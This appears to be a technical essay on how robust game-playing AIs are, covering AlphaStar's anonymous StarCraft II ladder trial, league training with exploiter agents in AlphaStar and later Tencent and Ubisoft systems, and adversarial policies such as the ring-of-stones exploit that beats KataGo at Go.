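DeepMind stopped the second stage while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, because players had identified the accounts after 50 games. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that players noticed three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. When they watched the replays, they saw actions that a human would find extremely difficult or impossible. For the final stage, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts, which it changed regularly.

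The final version won 61 of its 90 games, or 68%. On Blizzard's ratings, which measure strength much as Elo ratings do in chess, AlphaStar reached 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three were high enough for Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in each region. AlphaStar was therefore still very strong without the speed and the view of the map it had in December.

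It was probably not as strong as the best professionals. The paper gives a formula for the chance that a player rated r beats one rated s:

chance of winning ≈ Φ((r − s) / 568)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a lead of 0 points into a 50% chance and a lead of 568 into about 84%. The paper also gives TLO's average rating over his last 200 games as 6,336. From these figures, AlphaStar's expected win rates against him are:

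| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Expected win rate against TLO |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

These estimates are rough because AlphaStar played only 30 games with each race. The same formula gives each of its ratings a standard error of about 130 points, so its Protoss may have been stronger than TLO. Still, on these figures TLO, who lost 5–0 in December playing his second race, would have been the favourite against the later agent whichever race it played, though only narrowly against its Protoss.

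The formula also represents a player's strength as a single number. It gives every opponent with the same rating the same chance of winning, so it cannot account for a weaker player who has found a trick that works. AlphaStar's win rate followed the formula about as closely as the win rates of human players rated above 6,000 did. This is mildly reassuring, because if ordinary play often exposed a serious weakness, AlphaStar should have lost to low-rated opponents more often than the formula predicts.

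The trial provides much less evidence about deliberate exploitation. Opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so they had no reason to try a plan designed for it, and the changing accounts made it hard to use anything they had learned. The Conversation's *Robots can outwit us on the virtual battlefield* gives preventing this as a reason for the anonymity. Vinyals and colleagues wanted conditions that stayed roughly the same throughout the trial, and they write that these "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". The trial is therefore a good measure of strength against opponents who had not prepared for AlphaStar, which makes it nearly the opposite of the OpenAI Five trial.

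The trial also did not test AlphaStar on any map it hadn't trained on. Blizzard had changed the ladder's set of seven maps a few weeks before the trial. DeepMind did not retrain AlphaStar for the new maps and had it play only on the four that had stayed. This broke no rule, since human players may also exclude some maps.

### Weaknesses that players reported

Throughout the summer of 2019, players shared replays of games they thought they had played against AlphaStar. Korzekwa collected their reports that September, before DeepMind released its own record of the trial. Some of the reported weaknesses come from games that AlphaStar certainly played, but others come from games in which the player only guessed that the opponent was AlphaStar.

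| Behaviour | Source | Certainly AlphaStar? |
|---|---|---|
| Its whole army went back and forth after one transport | MaNa's game in January 2019 | Yes |
| It did not always catch several attacks at once | TLO, who advised DeepMind | Yes |
| It trapped itself in its base with its own buildings | Ladder replays | No |
| It crowded its army into a narrow passage to reach one well-placed enemy | Ladder replays | No |
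| It did not change a plan that was failing | Ladder replays | No |

The best clue to AlphaStar's identity was that it never used control groups, the shortcut keys that let human players select sets of units. Korzekwa knew of no strong human who plays without them. The Dutch player and commentator Lowko became suspicious near the end of a game he was winning, when his opponent flew workers into his base to fight and lifted its own buildings off the ground, which Terran players can do. He checked the replay afterwards and found that his opponent had used no control groups. Lowko, who was in the top 2% of players, won without setting out to exploit an AI.

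The missing control groups are useful evidence that an account was AlphaStar because they are unrelated to playing badly. Strange mistakes are less reliable evidence. If players suspect accounts because they make foolish mistakes, and then list those mistakes, AlphaStar will look more prone to them than it was. A player who lost to it in an ordinary way may never have saved the replay.

Korzekwa reports that the accounts most likely to be AlphaStar were winning 90–95% of their games early on, compared with 68% for the final version. This difference doesn't mean that AlphaStar got worse or that players had picked the wrong accounts, because the earlier versions started with no rating and met many weak opponents, while the final version started with a high rating and often played professionals.

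Only some items on the list would help an opponent. When an agent blocks the way out of its own base, its opponent has no obvious way to make that happen again. Crowding into a narrow passage is more serious, because an opponent could place a unit there as bait and wait for the army to come. It also resembles the confirmed fault in MaNa's game, where the whole army responded to a small threat. Keeping to a failing plan is the most serious if it is real, because an opponent could prepare a counter and rely on AlphaStar not to adjust. The January agent did much the same when it kept making basic units against a growing force of Immortals.

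Others who knew the system well also thought it still had weaknesses. In the October 2019 announcement of the final results, DeepMind quotes MaNa as saying that, as a professional, he could still spot some of them, though he doesn't say which. In a statement printed with the paper, TLO observed that AlphaStar missed things during several simultaneous attacks, which he meant as praise because it made AlphaStar more like a human opponent. David Churchill told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest AI for any StarCraft game but was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen.

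DeepMind released replays of all AlphaStar's ladder games when the paper came out, so anyone can check whether AlphaStar played a suspected game and look for these faults in the rest. The 29 games that the final version lost are the obvious place to start. Only further games against the same agent could show whether an opponent can cause its mistakes at will, even if the replays revealed all of them.

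### BlizzCon and afterwards

A few days after the paper appeared, visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention, could play AlphaStar knowing what it was. *Take That, Humans!* describes them standing in line "to get walloped", but gives no scores. These games are closer to OpenAI's 2017 event with the one-on-one Dota 2 bot, but they are much weaker evidence without a record of who played, how often, and what they tried. A visitor who queues for one game also has little chance to test a plan and return with a better one.

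DeepMind never held a formal series between AlphaStar and the best player in the world. It told Scientific American that it had met its benchmark and completed the StarCraft II challenge. With the paper, it published replays, pseudocode and a description of the neural network, but not the trained agents. Rebuilding one would be very expensive, because each of the twelve agents in the league had trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised processors.

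Nobody outside the project is publicly known to have had repeated access to the final version. TLO advised on its limits and is one of the paper's authors. MaNa came closest to being an outside tester in January 2019. He found something that worked in one game, but never got a second game against the same agent to see whether it would work again.

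## Why does self-play leave gaps, and how far does league training close them?

Hardly anyone knowingly played the same AlphaStar agent twice, so the best evidence about its gaps comes from experiments on how DeepMind trained it. Researchers at the game companies Tencent and Ubisoft later changed the training method and measured the results. All of this work is on learned agents and starts from two faults of self-play. An agent can forget how to beat strategies it used to beat, and it may never discover a strategy that works only after long practice.

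### Forgetting

The simplest form of self-play trains an agent against its current self, so each update makes it better at beating the way it plays now. DeepMind's example of how this can fail is rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that prefers rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and never makes real progress.

The same could happen with rushing, expanding and defending. An agent that always expands would learn to rush, which beats expanding 80% of the time. It would then learn to defend, which beats rushing 75% of the time, and then to expand again, which beats defending 70% of the time. After these three steps the agent is back where it started and again loses 80% of its games to a rush, but its developer would see steady progress because each version beats the one before.

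A neural network can also lose a skill gradually. Once no training opponent rushes, no game rewards the agent for stopping a rush. Updates that improve the rest of its play can then weaken its defence against rushes without making it lose more training games.

### Strategies that are weak until mastered

Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. To use air units, it would have to construct the right buildings in the right order and then control the new units well in battle, over thousands of steps. Its first attempts would be clumsy and lose games, so training would teach it to stop building air units.

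The early air attack from the first section would win 65% of games against the "unexploitable" mixture. But if the agent's first air attacks win only 10% of the time and its ground attacks win 50%, it will stop using air attacks long before it can play them well. Its training opponents are copies of itself, so they stop too, and the agent never has to defend against a good air attack.

Keeping old versions as opponents can prevent forgetting, but it doesn't help here because no old version ever mastered the missing strategy.

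### From fictitious to prioritised self-play

Fictitious self-play trains each new version against all earlier ones, picked with equal probability. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the equal mixture of versions converges to a Nash equilibrium, such as the one worked out earlier for the three plans.

This guarantee applies only to a player that picks one of the saved versions at random before each game. The newest version on its own might still rush every time. The proof also assumes that each new version is the best possible response to the mixture, but real training only finds a good one.

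Fictitious self-play is also slow, because the agent spends many games on old versions that it beats almost every time. AlphaStar's developers therefore introduced prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses difficult opponents more often. The chance of playing a saved opponent B is:

chance of playing B = (1 − w_B)^p / Σ (1 − w_C)^p

Here w_B is the agent's current win rate against B, and the sum runs over every candidate opponent C. A higher p concentrates more of the training on the hardest opponents. The table shows how an agent would divide its games among three opponents that it beats 95%, 60% and 20% of the time. The last column uses the weight w(1 − w) instead.

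| Agent's win rate | Equal chances | p = 1 | p = 2 | w(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 4% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 60% | 33% | 32% | 20% | 54% |
| 20% | 33% | 64% | 80% | 36% |

With p = 1, the weights are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.80, which add up to 1.25, so the hardest opponent gets 0.80 / 1.25 = 64% of the games.

The weighting matters most when a single opponent has found a flaw. Suppose a league has 900 saved players, and the agent beats 899 of them 95% of the time but always loses to the last. Its average win rate is 94.9%, and fixing the flaw would raise that by only about 0.1 percentage points. If every opponent were equally likely to be chosen, the agent would meet this one once in 900 games. With p = 2, the agent would meet this opponent in 31% of its games.

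But an agent learns little from an opponent that beats it every time. Weighting opponents by w(1 − w), where w is the agent's win rate against each one, favours those of about its own strength. AlphaStar's developers used this weighting for main agents that were struggling and for some of the agents trained to beat the main agents. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* also used it for microRTS agents in 2026, estimating each win rate from the last 32 games and choosing 10% of opponents uniformly at random.

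### AlphaStar's league

In ordinary self-play, every agent tries to win. DeepMind compares the league to a human player who practises with friends, whose job is to expose the player's flaws and not to beat everyone. The league trained twelve agents at once:

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 (one per race) | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | Each other and all saved players | The main agents | All saved players |
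| Saves a frozen copy | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating the whole league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Returns to its starting point | Never | After every save | After a quarter of saves |

At about 50,000 steps a second, 2 billion steps took roughly eleven hours. By the end of the 44 days, the league had saved almost 900 players.

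Main agents are the ones that DeepMind wanted to use after training. They spent 35% of their games on self-play, which included games against the current main agents of the other races, and 50% on prioritised games against every saved player. To counter forgetting, they played the last 15% against past main exploiters and against old main agents that they could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, they did more self-play instead.

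A main exploiter trains to find weaknesses in the current main agents. If it wins less than 20% of its games, it can train against their earlier versions first. League exploiters train to find strategies that no saved player can beat. Exploiters don't have to be hard to beat, so they can use tricks that any prepared opponent would stop. Resetting them to their starting point encourages different tricks.

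The exploiters need to start from an agent that already plays reasonably well. Every agent began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games from the top 22% of players. Later training penalized agents when their action probabilities differed greatly from the imitation agent's.

Main agents had a further incentive to use human strategies. Before a game, the training system could pick a human player's record, which listed the first 20 units and buildings the player made, along with what else they had made. It then rewarded the agent for following that record as well as for winning. An agent could earn some reward for building air units even while it was losing with them, so it had a chance to practise until they became useful. When AlphaStar played humans on the ladder, it chose its own opening.

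### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the method in shorter training runs, with Protoss against Protoss on a single map. They measured performance in Elo ratings, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "elite" bot scores 603.

The first comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. The last column shows an agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it did worst against, averaged over training.

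| Training opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced an agent only 21 Elo points weaker than the mixed scheme did, but on average that agent lost more than half its games to one of its own past versions. This weakness would not have been visible from the Elo rating alone. Fictitious self-play prevented forgetting about as well as the mixed scheme but produced a much weaker agent in the same amount of training. Agents improve quickly in self-play because their opponents match their current level, and games against old versions preserve what they have learned.

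The next comparison kept the mixed scheme and added exploiters:

| League | Elo of main agent | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Under the paper's rating formula, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to a 67% win rate for the stronger agent, although the approximation printed beside it gives 76%. About a third of the test opponents, 20 in all, were league exploiters from a full training run. This may have favoured agents that had practised against league exploiters, so part of the last gain could reflect familiarity with that type of opponent.

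Relative population performance compares whole leagues. Every agent in league A plays every agent in league B, which gives a win-rate table M. Each side then chooses the mixture of its own agents that does best when the other side also chooses well. If these equilibrium mixtures are a for league A and b for league B, A's score is:

RPP(A) = aᵀMb

The measure is league A's expected win rate when both sides choose their mixtures this way. Suppose league A has a rusher and an expander, while league B has a rusher, an expander and a defender, with the win rates used earlier. League A does best by rushing two-thirds of the time and expanding otherwise. League B does best by rushing 60% of the time and defending otherwise. League A then wins 40% of games. Adding a hundred more rushers to league A would not change that win rate, because the measure rises only when a new strategy improves the league's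 mixture.

The value depends on which opposing population a league faces, so the rise from 6% to 62% matters more than the absolute numbers. The rise is good evidence that exploiters added useful strategies that main agents did not find on their own, but the measure does not cover strategies that neither population contains.

Human games had the largest effect of anything in these tests:

| Use of human games | Elo |
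|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no further training | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point for training | 1,020 |
| Penalty for departing from human play added | 1,400 |
| Rewards for following human records added | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent was weaker than the game's "very easy" bot, which scored 418. Starting from imitation was not enough, since training then added only 84 points. The agents needed the penalty and the rewards to keep trying human strategies as they improved. AlphaStar's league therefore relied largely on strategies people had already found to solve the discovery problem. The 2026 Generals.io agent succeeded without human games, but in a much simpler game.

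### Seventeen held-out strategies

DeepMind tested the league against 17 validation agents, which it trained without exploiters and kept out of the league. Each followed one hand-picked strategy, such as an early attack with flying units or a "cannon rush", in which a player builds defensive cannons beside the enemy base.

The main agents beat a growing share of the validation agents as training went on. The chart's caption evidently reverses the two sides. It describes the share of validation agents that beat the main agents, but then calls a rise in that share a sign of robustness. The vertical axis gives the percentage of validation strategies beaten, and the main text also describes the main agents as improving.

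This is better evidence than games within the league, but the test is fairly easy. A strategy counted as beaten once the main agents won more than 80 of 160 games, so one that still won 49% of the time would count. The validation agents were new to the main agents, but their strategies were less new, because they came from the same kind of human records that the main agents had learned to follow. DeepMind's researchers had also thought of these strategies in advance. The test therefore shows robustness to strategies that the designers could name. A league can add the strategies that its exploiters find, but it doesn't directly protect against any others.

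Including a strategy in AlphaStar's validation set did not guarantee that the agent could stop a human who used it. The set included a cannon rush, but Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), who watched replays of AlphaStar's ladder games for *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, report that Grandmaster players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. They also found that it rarely scouted effectively. The replays include games by weaker, earlier versions, so these losses may not describe the final agent.

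### Three million cycles

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind also counted the cycles of three players in the finished league in which each player beats the next in at least 70% of games. They found around 3,000,000 that involved at least one exploiter and around 200 that involved only main agents.

These totals exaggerate the difference, because exploiters made up most of the league. Judging by how often main agents saved copies, about 250 to 300 of the nearly 900 players were main agents. On that estimate, cycles were still hundreds of times rarer among main agents, forming in less than 0.01% of possible trios, compared with about 2.5% of trios that included an exploiter.

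New main agents consistently beat older ones, so they were not cycling through strategies, as can happen in plain self-play. This is strong evidence against forgetting, but much weaker evidence that the agents could handle unfamiliar strategies, since new agents could keep beating older ones even if they all shared the same weakness.

### Strong agents or weak exploiters?

The main exploiters became less successful as training went on. DeepMind took this as a sign that the main agents had grown more robust. It could also mean that the exploiters were too weak to find the remaining flaws, since each had at most about 22 hours to get from imitating humans to beating an agent that might have trained for 40 days.

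In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league at Tencent with far less computing power. AlphaStar's league produced games about 73 times as fast as theirs. They trained only Zerg against Zerg on one map, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Giving each exploiter as many training steps as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent.

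In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, a Zergling rush or a push with Roaches (a tougher ranged unit). The league as a whole also built few kinds of units. League training therefore produces variety only if the exploiters are strong enough to beat a main agent that relies on so few strategies.

### TStarBot-X

To give exploiters a better start, Han and colleagues at Tencent trained six versions of the imitation agent, each on human games with a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. An exploiter could start from one of these versions and specialise.

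Some exploiters could also continue from an earlier attempt. At the start of each training period, if any saved attempts had won between 20% and 50% of their games against the main agent, the exploiter continued from the one with the highest win rate among these. This gave promising strategies more time to develop without filling the league with opponents too strong for the main agent to learn from.

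The researchers also added hand-written rules to the main agent's training. These encouraged it to prepare a building for anti-air units after seeing enemy air units, and to produce Overseers, which can detect hidden units, after seeing Lurkers, which attack from underground. The rules covered a few situations, and further training could then refine the actions they encouraged. In the last 15 days of the 57-day run, the researchers penalized the agent for departing from its previous version during the first four minutes of each game.

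In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters clearly improved the main agents' relative population performance against the main agents from the copied AlphaStar league, but raised the whole league's score only slightly. The hand-written rules helped a little, and the penalty for moving away from the previous version helped much more.

The final agent adapted its army to its opponent's, building anti-air Hydralisks against Mutalisks and more Overseers against Lurkers. Both responses are sensible, but the hand-written rules had encouraged them, so they are weak evidence that league training produced them. On the last day of training, the agent still lost most games to a few of the newest exploiters.

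TStarBot-X beat two players ranked Master, the league below Grandmaster, 11–0 and 13–0. It then beat two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. The Grandmaster who won a game thought the bot multitasked poorly, including when an opponent forced it to multitask. TLO noticed something similar in AlphaStar. But nobody played TStarBot-X long enough to develop and repeat a counter.

Han and colleagues also counted the units in AlphaStar's ladder replays. In games between two Zerg players, its Zerg agent seemed to build only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. The final version played only six such games and won five, so this narrow range did not obviously hurt it. But the replays show that a varied league can still produce an agent with a narrow style in some match-ups.

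### ROA-Star

A later Tencent system, ROA-Star, gave each exploiter a definite strategy to try. Huang and colleagues selected 193 strategy records from human games between Protoss players and kept track of how well the main agent used each. At each restart, they set up an exploiter in one of three ways:

| Share of restarts | Starting point | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Imitation agent | Free choice, as in AlphaStar |
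| 30% | Current main agent | One with which the main agent often wins |
| 50% | Imitation agent | One that the main agent carries out badly |

Exploiters that start as copies of the main agent can refine a strong strategy until they find small errors in the main agent's unit control. Exploiters given a strategy that the main agent plays badly address the discovery problem directly, because they keep practising what it has neglected.

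Rewarding an agent for resembling a build order did not always make it learn the build order. AlphaStar's reward was based on how many changes it would take to turn the agent's build order into the human one. On unfamiliar strategies, agents collected this reward by making the common units and skipping the crucial ones. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded each correct item until the first mistake and pushed the agent towards the item it had missed. On six neglected build orders, agents trained with AlphaStar's reward never learned to produce the last item in the correct sequence, while agents trained with the new method did so between 50% and 80% of the time. AlphaStar may therefore have preserved fewer strategies from its human records than the number of records suggests.

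ROA-Star also included a separate model, trained on human games to predict what the opponent had hidden in the fog of war. The agent used the model's predictions and earned a reward every 30 seconds if new information had made them more accurate, which encouraged it to scout.

The researchers trained new agents with AlphaStar's method on their own computing resources and compared versions of the method after five days. All the agents played Protoss against Protoss on one map. The table gives each main agent's lowest win rate against any other version's main agent.

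| Training method | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| With random strategies for exploiters | 12% |
| With opponent prediction and scouting | 19% |
| With ROA-Star's exploiters | 21% |
| Full ROA-Star | 50% |

The two changes together helped much more than either did alone. This may be because an agent learns from playing exploiters what an unusual attack looks like and how to stop it, but it also needs to detect the attack before it arrives. In a separate test against four chosen strategies, prediction and scouting helped most against Stalkers that teleport short distances, raising the agent's win rate from 22% to 52%. Against the other three strategies, its win rate rose by six to ten percentage points.

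After ten days, the researchers tested both main agents against every saved player from both leagues:

| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 21.6% | 78.4% |

The copy of AlphaStar won 70% of its games on average, but one opponent beat it 99% of the time. Some of the gap must come from ROA-Star's greater general strength.

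The experiment shows that better exploiters and better scouting made an agent more robust for the same amount of computation. It does not show that the original AlphaStar had a weakness as severe as the copy's, because the copy's main agent trained for only ten days and took about a twentieth as many steps as an original main agent did in 44 days. Late in training, the copied league's exploiters also lost their edge over the main agent, while ROA-Star's exploiters remained evenly matched with theirs. An exploiter's failure to beat the main agent is therefore weak evidence that the main agent has no flaws left.

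### Twenty games against each professional

Unlike AlphaStar, ROA-Star also played repeated games against the same people. After it had trained for 50 days, three professional Protoss players each played 20 games against it, in two sessions a week apart. They could study replays during the breaks, and the researchers encouraged them to try different methods to find its weaknesses. Two of the three chose to be paid 150 yuan for each win and 50 for each loss.

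| Player | ROA-Star's wins | Player's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Cyan | 12 | 8 |
| Jieshi | 10 | 10 |
| MacSed | 10 | 10 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could keep beating the agent, since it won at least half its games against each player. But its win rate fell as the players learned more about it. It would have won a best-of-five match against each of them, so it must have won at least three of the first five games. Jieshi and MacSed each won ten of their 20 games, so at least eight of those wins must have come in the last fifteen.

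Chance could explain part of this change, which was less severe than the one-on-one Dota 2 bot's collapse. Still, the results are better evidence of robustness than short matches between strangers. They suggest that the agent's weaknesses took time to find and gave good players a modest advantage. The games covered only one race and one map.

ROA-Star also played two best-of-three matches against herO, who was the second-ranked professional Protoss player at the time. It won the first 2–0 and lost the second 2–1.

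### Minimax Exploiter

An exploiter that receives a reward only for winning must play many complete games before it learns which moves helped. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, used the main agent's own judgement to speed this up. The main agent they trained estimates how good each possible action is. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a position that looks bad for the main agent should be good for the exploiter. The exploiter's reward before the end of a game is therefore:

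reward = game reward − αγV

V is the main agent's estimate of its prospects in the next position if it takes its best action. The discount factor γ gives later results slightly less weight, and α controls how much the exploiter relies on the estimate. The researchers also shifted this extra reward so that it was never positive, because an exploiter might otherwise prolong a good position to keep collecting it.

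The main agent's estimates can be wrong, especially in situations it has rarely met. An exploiter that relied only on them would look for positions the main agent already rates as bad, and might miss those where the agent is losing but predicts a win. The researchers therefore kept α, the weight on these estimates, small. In a Connect 4 test with an imperfect opponent, an exploiter that used only the opponent's estimates failed to learn, while one that also counted the final result learned quickly.

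They then trained leagues for *For Honor*, Ubisoft's sword-fighting game, a much narrower test than real-time strategy. An exploiter counted as successful once it won 85% of duels against a frozen main agent. In just over 100 hours, the league with the new method produced 16 successful exploiters, compared with 13 for the ordinary method. Its main agent won 80% of 1,000 duels against the one trained with ordinary exploiters.

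More exploiters did not always produce a better main agent. In shorter runs, exploiters with an extra penalty for being hit succeeded more often than ordinary ones, but the main agent trained with them lost 67% of its duels against the one trained with ordinary exploiters. A league can apparently fill up with exploiters that do little to improve the main agent. In these tests the main agents played only each other, so the results don't show how they would handle an unfamiliar human.

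### Leagues in other games in 2026

Experiments in 2026, most of them in games much simpler than StarCraft, give mixed results on how much variety a league needs. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that training against saved older versions of themselves made agents slightly weaker in a card game. These agents won 40.6% of games against the strongest test bot, compared with 43.5% for agents that trained only against their current selves. Variety might help with longer training, according to the paper. Because the test bots were fixed, the results measure strength, not forgetting or exploitability. The results are consistent with AlphaStar's experiments, where plain self-play produced strong but forgetful agents.

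The card-game experiment in *Alpha-Kitten*, described earlier, supports training against varied opponents. The training recipe that did best against outside opponents (a random player, a hand-written bot and two language models) differed from another recipe in only one setting, which kept more fixed opponents in training. The researchers recorded how often agents met fixed opponents for only some of the recipes, so it is less certain that these opponents explain the result than that the recipe did best.

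League training did better in *Learning to Contest* (2026), where agents share resources and must stop a selfish player from taking too much. On the paper's measure of exploitability, a group without any defence scores 6. Agents that trained against one fixed selfish opponent scored between 1.90 and 2.24, and those that trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51. Training against a single fixed opponent did not teach the agents when to resist.

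Leagues usually contain only opponents trained to play well, so an agent may get little practice against ordinary mistakes. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker system, therefore adds hand-made weak players to its league, along with many past versions of the agent.

Simple human tactics can still beat agents trained this way. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests in a fighting game with agents trained by league and related methods. The agents had learned to defend when a human attacked, but players could beat them fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks.

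## Can an opponent be trained to beat a strong frozen agent?

League training uses exploiters to improve an agent while it is still learning. Researchers can also train an exploiter against a finished agent to find its remaining weaknesses. They call such an opponent an adversarial policy because it is trained to beat that agent rather than to play well in general.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this against a frozen full-game StarCraft agent as strong as AlphaStar. The closest evidence comes from a weaker StarCraft II agent and from the board game Go. In Go, an opponent trained to exploit a superhuman program won more than 97% of its games against that program, even though it loses to amateurs.

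### Treating the agent as part of the game

The researchers freeze the agent and treat it as part of the game, like the map or the rules. Suppose that in state s the exploiter takes action a and the frozen agent takes action b with probability π(b | s). The chance that the game moves to state s′ is then:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum runs over every action available to the frozen agent. Since π never changes, a given action by the exploiter in a given state has fixed probabilities of leading to each result. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this. The exploiter can learn these probabilities by playing, so it doesn't need to know π. If the frozen agent remembers earlier events, s has to include its memory.

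Guo and colleagues' exploiter could only play games against the frozen agent and see both sides' rewards. The attacks on Go programs also needed some access to the frozen agent's network. The exploiter could enter any position and see which moves the network favoured, but it could not see the network's parameters.

Both kinds of attack take a great many games, so a slow agent is hard to attack. SearchBot, the agent for the board game Diplomacy described in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), usually needed at least a minute per turn. So its developers trained a fast network to imitate it and attacked the copy, which was almost certainly easier to exploit than the original. For *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), researchers sped up training enough to attack a searching agent directly.

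An exploiter may be weak against everyone else because it has practised against only one opponent. If it trained against the always-rushing bot from the earlier example, it would learn to defend every time and would then lose most of its games to players who expand.

This narrowness helps distinguish an exploit from better play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for a cycle in which the exploiter beats the frozen agent, the frozen agent beats an ordinary player, and the ordinary player beats the exploiter. They also recorded how much computation the exploiter needed, because anyone with enough computation could train a stronger player.

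### A test in StarCraft II

Guo and colleagues did use StarCraft II, with two Zerg players playing the full game, but on a small map designed for training. The frozen agent chose among 165 large-scale actions, such as constructing a building or producing a type of unit. It won over 94% of its games against every level of the built-in AI they tested.

Players in this version of the game received small rewards for collecting resources and killing enemies, as well as a reward for the result, so an exploiter could raise its own score without doing its opponent much harm. To prevent this, the researchers trained the exploiter to maximise the difference between its own expected reward and the frozen agent's. This exploiter won 98% of its games, while one trained by the older method, which used only its own reward, won 31%. When the researchers rewarded only the result, the older method also reached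 98%.

Another exploiter, trained only to minimise the frozen agent's reward, never won or drew a game. The players start in opposite corners, and by the time the exploiter reached the enemy base, the frozen agent usually had an army strong enough to stop it.

The exploiter may have won 98% of its games because it was the stronger player, so the win rate doesn't show that the frozen agent was brittle. The exploiter also avoided defeat in 92% of its games against a second agent it had not trained against, though the second agent could have shared a weakness with the frozen one. In another test, the researchers hid the exploiter from the frozen agent. If the exploiter had been winning by confusing the agent with strange behaviour, this should have helped the agent a great deal. In a simulated penalty shootout between two robots, hiding the opponent raised the share of games that the frozen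 agent won or drew from 14% to 94%. In StarCraft II, the share rose only from 2% to 24%.

The frozen agent could also still improve a lot. After further training on a mix of ordinary games and games against the exploiter, its win rate against the second agent rose from 46% to 83%.

In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Peng, Zheng and colleagues attacked StarCraft II agents that fight small battles without an economy. Their attackers controlled neutral units and cut the agents' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps. *StarCraft+* (2025) pits learning algorithms against each other, which mainly measures their relative strength. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) measures robustness by an agent's worst result against a fixed set of reference agents, so it can reveal only weaknesses those agents already exploit.

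### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it, learned by self-play and searches ahead before each move. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best humans.

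The exploiter started with a random network and first played early versions of KataGo. As it began to win, it moved on to later versions, and then to opponents that searched more. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

One exploiter won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and the exploiter then lost all of its next 1,000 games. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes an earlier attack on AlphaZero that also exploited mistakes about scoring at the end of the game.

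They repeated the training against the repaired program and got an exploiter with a completely different method:

| KataGo's search | Passing rule | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | No | 50 | 72% |

Training this exploiter took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but a search of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. Human amateurs could beat the exploiter, so it had not beaten KataGo by playing better Go.

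### The ring of stones

The new exploiter wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a smaller enemy group. The exploiter then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A competent human would see the danger and save the stones. KataGo's network usually predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and its confidence often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

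Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the method from the exploiter's game records. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Other people have since used the method against the strong Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The exploiter beat Leela Zero in only 6% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. It was still predicting KataGo's replies when playing them, while a person who understood the method could adjust to a different opponent.

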